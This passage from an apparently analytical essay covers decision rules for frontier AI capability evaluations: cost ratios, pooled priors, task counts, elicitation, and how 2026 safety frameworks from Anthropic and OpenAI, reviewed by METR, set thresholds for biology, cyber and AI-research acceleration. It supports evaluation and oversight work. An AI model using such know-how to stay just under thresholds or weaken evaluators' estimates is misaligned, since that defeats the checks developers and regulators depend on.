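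A regulator, or a board with members from outside the company, is better placed than the evaluator or the developer to choose R, and should do so before anyone sees the results. The evaluator shouldn't choose R because it is a judgement about harm, not measurement. The developer shouldn't choose it alone because it has a reason to set R too low, since it loses sales and time from a false alarm while much of the harm from a miss falls on other people.

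R also depends on the action. Adding filters is a much smaller loss than cancelling a release, so a lower probability justifies it. If a miss is 49 times as bad as adding filters unnecessarily, the cut-off is 2%, and all three results justify the filters.

The rule assumes that acting prevents all the harm. If the safeguards stop only half of it, a ratio of nine becomes 4.5 and the cut-off rises to 18%, just above the mixture's 16%. The rule also treats a system at 51% as if it were as dangerous as one at 90%. If both errors, a miss and a false alarm, instead get worse in proportion to the distance from the threshold, plain shrinkage justifies acting only when a miss is about 40 times as bad per percentage point as a false alarm, because nearly all the probability above 50% lies just above it. For the mixture, the figure is slightly over nine.

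### What more tasks buy

More tasks give the system's own results more weight. The table shows the probability that the system is above the threshold if it keeps solving half of the tasks.

| Solved | No pooling | Plain shrinkage | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 24 | 50% | 8% | 16% |
| 24 of 48 | 50% | 12% | 21% |
| 48 of 96 | 50% | 19% | 27% |

With 48 tasks, plain shrinkage also passes the 10% cut-off, and the three analyses lead to the same decision. But no number of tasks will show whether a system that solves exactly half is above or below 50%. Adding tasks helps more when the true rate is further from 50%. If the system kept solving 60% of tasks, the plain pooled probability would rise from 24% with 24 tasks to 50% with 48 and 81% with 96.

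An evaluator can estimate beforehand whether more tasks are worth buying. Suppose a false alarm costs 1 unit and a miss costs 9. Under plain shrinkage, doing nothing now has an expected cost of 9 × 0.079 = 0.71. Another 24 tasks would change the decision if the system solved at least 12 of them, which has a 26% chance under the pooled model. Running them would lower the expected cost, averaged over all possible results, to 0.42, so they are worth buying if they cost less than 0.29 units. If a false alarm meant a delay costing $10 million, that would be $2.9 million, many times what METR spent on timing people for its original suite. The calculation relies on the same prior as the estimate, so it undervalues new tasks if the system is more unusual than the prior allows.

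New tasks should usually come from new families. With six families of four tasks each and a within-family correlation of 0.3, doubling the size of each family raises the effective number of tasks from 12.6 to only 15.5, while doubling the number of families raises it to 25.

Spending on better elicitation is sometimes more useful than spending on more tasks. If a larger token budget would raise the system's success rate by b, testing with the small budget adds b² to the expected squared error of the score. Adding 24 tasks removes half the sampling variance, or 0.005. If the two options cost the same, the larger budget is the better choice when b is more than √0.005, or about 7 percentage points. AISI found that the gain differs greatly between benchmarks, so a short trial on a few tasks should come first. Refusals can also make a score too low. They lowered the results of several of Anthropic's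 biology tests, so for those it used scores from an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

Testing some thresholds would take far more tasks than anyone has. In its January note on time horizons, METR estimated that measuring a horizon at 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% were impossible, no system could score above 98%, and every system would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

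### Thresholds in the documents of 2026

A threshold stated as a single number gives no guidance for results close to that number. AISI made this criticism in 2025, citing Anthropic's safety policy as an example. It asked whether, with a threshold of 25% correct answers, a score of 24.9% is harmless and 25.1% risky, and argued for decision rules based on probabilities.

The main thresholds in the 2026 documents are mostly descriptions rather than numerical cutoffs. OpenAI counts a system as Critical for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems". A system also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Evaluators can disagree about whether a system meets such a threshold because they may differ on what counts as "many".

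Anthropic also states its judgements about chemical and biological weapons in words rather than numbers. A system passes the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. It passes the upper threshold, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. When assessing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a system passes CB-1, and treated Mythos 5.1 as if it had. It judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2. In June, Anthropic had called the CB-2 decision for Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

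These phrases are candid, but they could describe a 5% chance or a 40% chance, which can lead to opposite decisions under the cost rule. Anthropic's actions are more informative. It gave Mythos 5 and 5.1 wider biological safeguards than its weaker systems, although it had concluded that neither reached CB-2. OpenAI also acted before it was sure, tightening its internal security once it determined that Astra "might reach" the Critical level (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). Both decisions fit a rule in which precautions with small downsides start at a low probability.

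The tests that inform these judgements give numerical scores, and some of the margins are small. Mythos 5.1 passed Anthropic's benchmark on one of the two virology tasks by 0.01. On a separate set of virology questions, an update to the test software changed Opus 5's score from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic did not consider these differences meaningful, and the same caution applies to the 0.01 margin.

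The DNA-screening test has a different weakness, which is that a system must meet every criterion for all ten pathogens to reach even "low concern". If each pathogen were one independent attempt, a system with a 90% success rate would clear all ten only 35% of the time. Mythos 5.1 cleared one of the ten. Anthropic plans to drop the test because it doubts that the results show whether the designs would work biologically.

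Anthropic makes better use of a score threshold in CoBench, which tests whether a system can diagnose real faults that the company's engineers solved, given the company's code and messages from just before. Anthropic thinks a system able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. A score well below that is evidence that the system can't replace them, but a higher score wouldn't prove that it can.

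In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic's November decision that the next system had not reached CB-2 for biology, but asked what higher number would have changed that decision. Experts estimated that reproducing one exercise's results without the system would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Unless a threshold is set beforehand, a reader can't tell whether 15 days is close to it.

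### A factor of two

The clearest dispute about a numerical threshold concerns AI research. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's policy from July sets the threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to the research, and that the increase must plausibly be due to AI.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR read an unpublished version in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

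METR's main estimate, from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, was 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the uncertainty is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, there is nearly a 40% chance that the factor is above the threshold of 2, but a reader who looked only at the point estimate would conclude that Anthropic was below it. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each system's score. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted about equally well.

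The comparison group mattered too. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included systems from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its systems may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. The fit can't show which explanation is right. An evaluator with a threshold of 2 who published only one of these figures would hide the most important choice in the analysis.

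METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. Cotra, who took no part in METR's assessment, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A few days later, the company again decided that its new system did not cross the threshold, and Mowshowitz objected. Some of this disagreement is about the meaning of the threshold, which Anthropic had recently changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

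Published intervals also need a definition. Anthropic gives Mythos 5.1 an index score of 162.0, with a 95% interval of 158.2 to 169.0, computed by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. For a simple average, results from such subsamples vary half as much as results from entirely new sets of benchmarks would. If the index behaves similarly, an interval that allowed for the choice of benchmarks would be about twice as wide.

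### What to put in the report

The report should show how much of the result comes from the new system and how much from its predecessors. For the cyber suite, one table is enough for the summary.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threshold and cost ratio | 50%; a miss is nine times as costly as a false alarm, so act above 10% |
| Result without pooling | 50% (31–69%); 50% chance of exceeding the threshold |
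| Plain pooled result | 40% (26–54%); 8% chance |
| Mixture prior, the main analysis | 42% (27–62%); 16% chance |
| Group borrowed from | Earlier systems on similar tasks with the same tools and token budget; no known difference in how developers built them |
| Weight on the system's own score | 0.50 under plain shrinkage |
| Priors | Normal, mean 30%, standard deviation 10 points; the mixture gives this 80% and a uniform prior 20% |
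| Conflict test | z = 1.41, no conflict; would miss a system with a true rate of 60% about a third of the time |
| Other defensible models | Beta prior, 11% chance; trend by release date, 8%; general index with its errors counted, 60% |

The last row should include models that lead to a different decision, with the reasons for and against each. Here the index is the one to debate, because it is the only model under which the system is more likely to be above the threshold than below it. AISI defends priors on the grounds that stating them lets other researchers criticise them, but this works only if the report also shows how changing them affects the results. Kinniment and colleagues give robustness checks their own section and put the modelling details in appendices.

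When evidence is secret, the report can still show where the conclusion depends on it. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An outside reviewer with access to the private material can check whether the conclusion follows. METR did this for Anthropic's February 2026 report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

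The evaluator should write the analysis plan before seeing any results. Someone who chooses the model afterwards can pick a probability from 8% to 60% and justify either decision without making an arithmetic error. The plan should specify the main analysis, the group, the priors, the cost ratio and the rule for discarding faulty tasks. It should also specify what the evaluator will do if the conflict test fails, such as running a reserve set of tasks. If publishing the plan would reveal the tasks, the developer can file it with an outside evaluator instead.

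Some departures from the plan will still be necessary. The dated change log in OpenAI's card for Astra records that the company corrected the system's scores on a health benchmark on 22 September because it had set up the earlier tests wrongly. A capability report can log departures from its plan in the same way, giving the result before and after each change.
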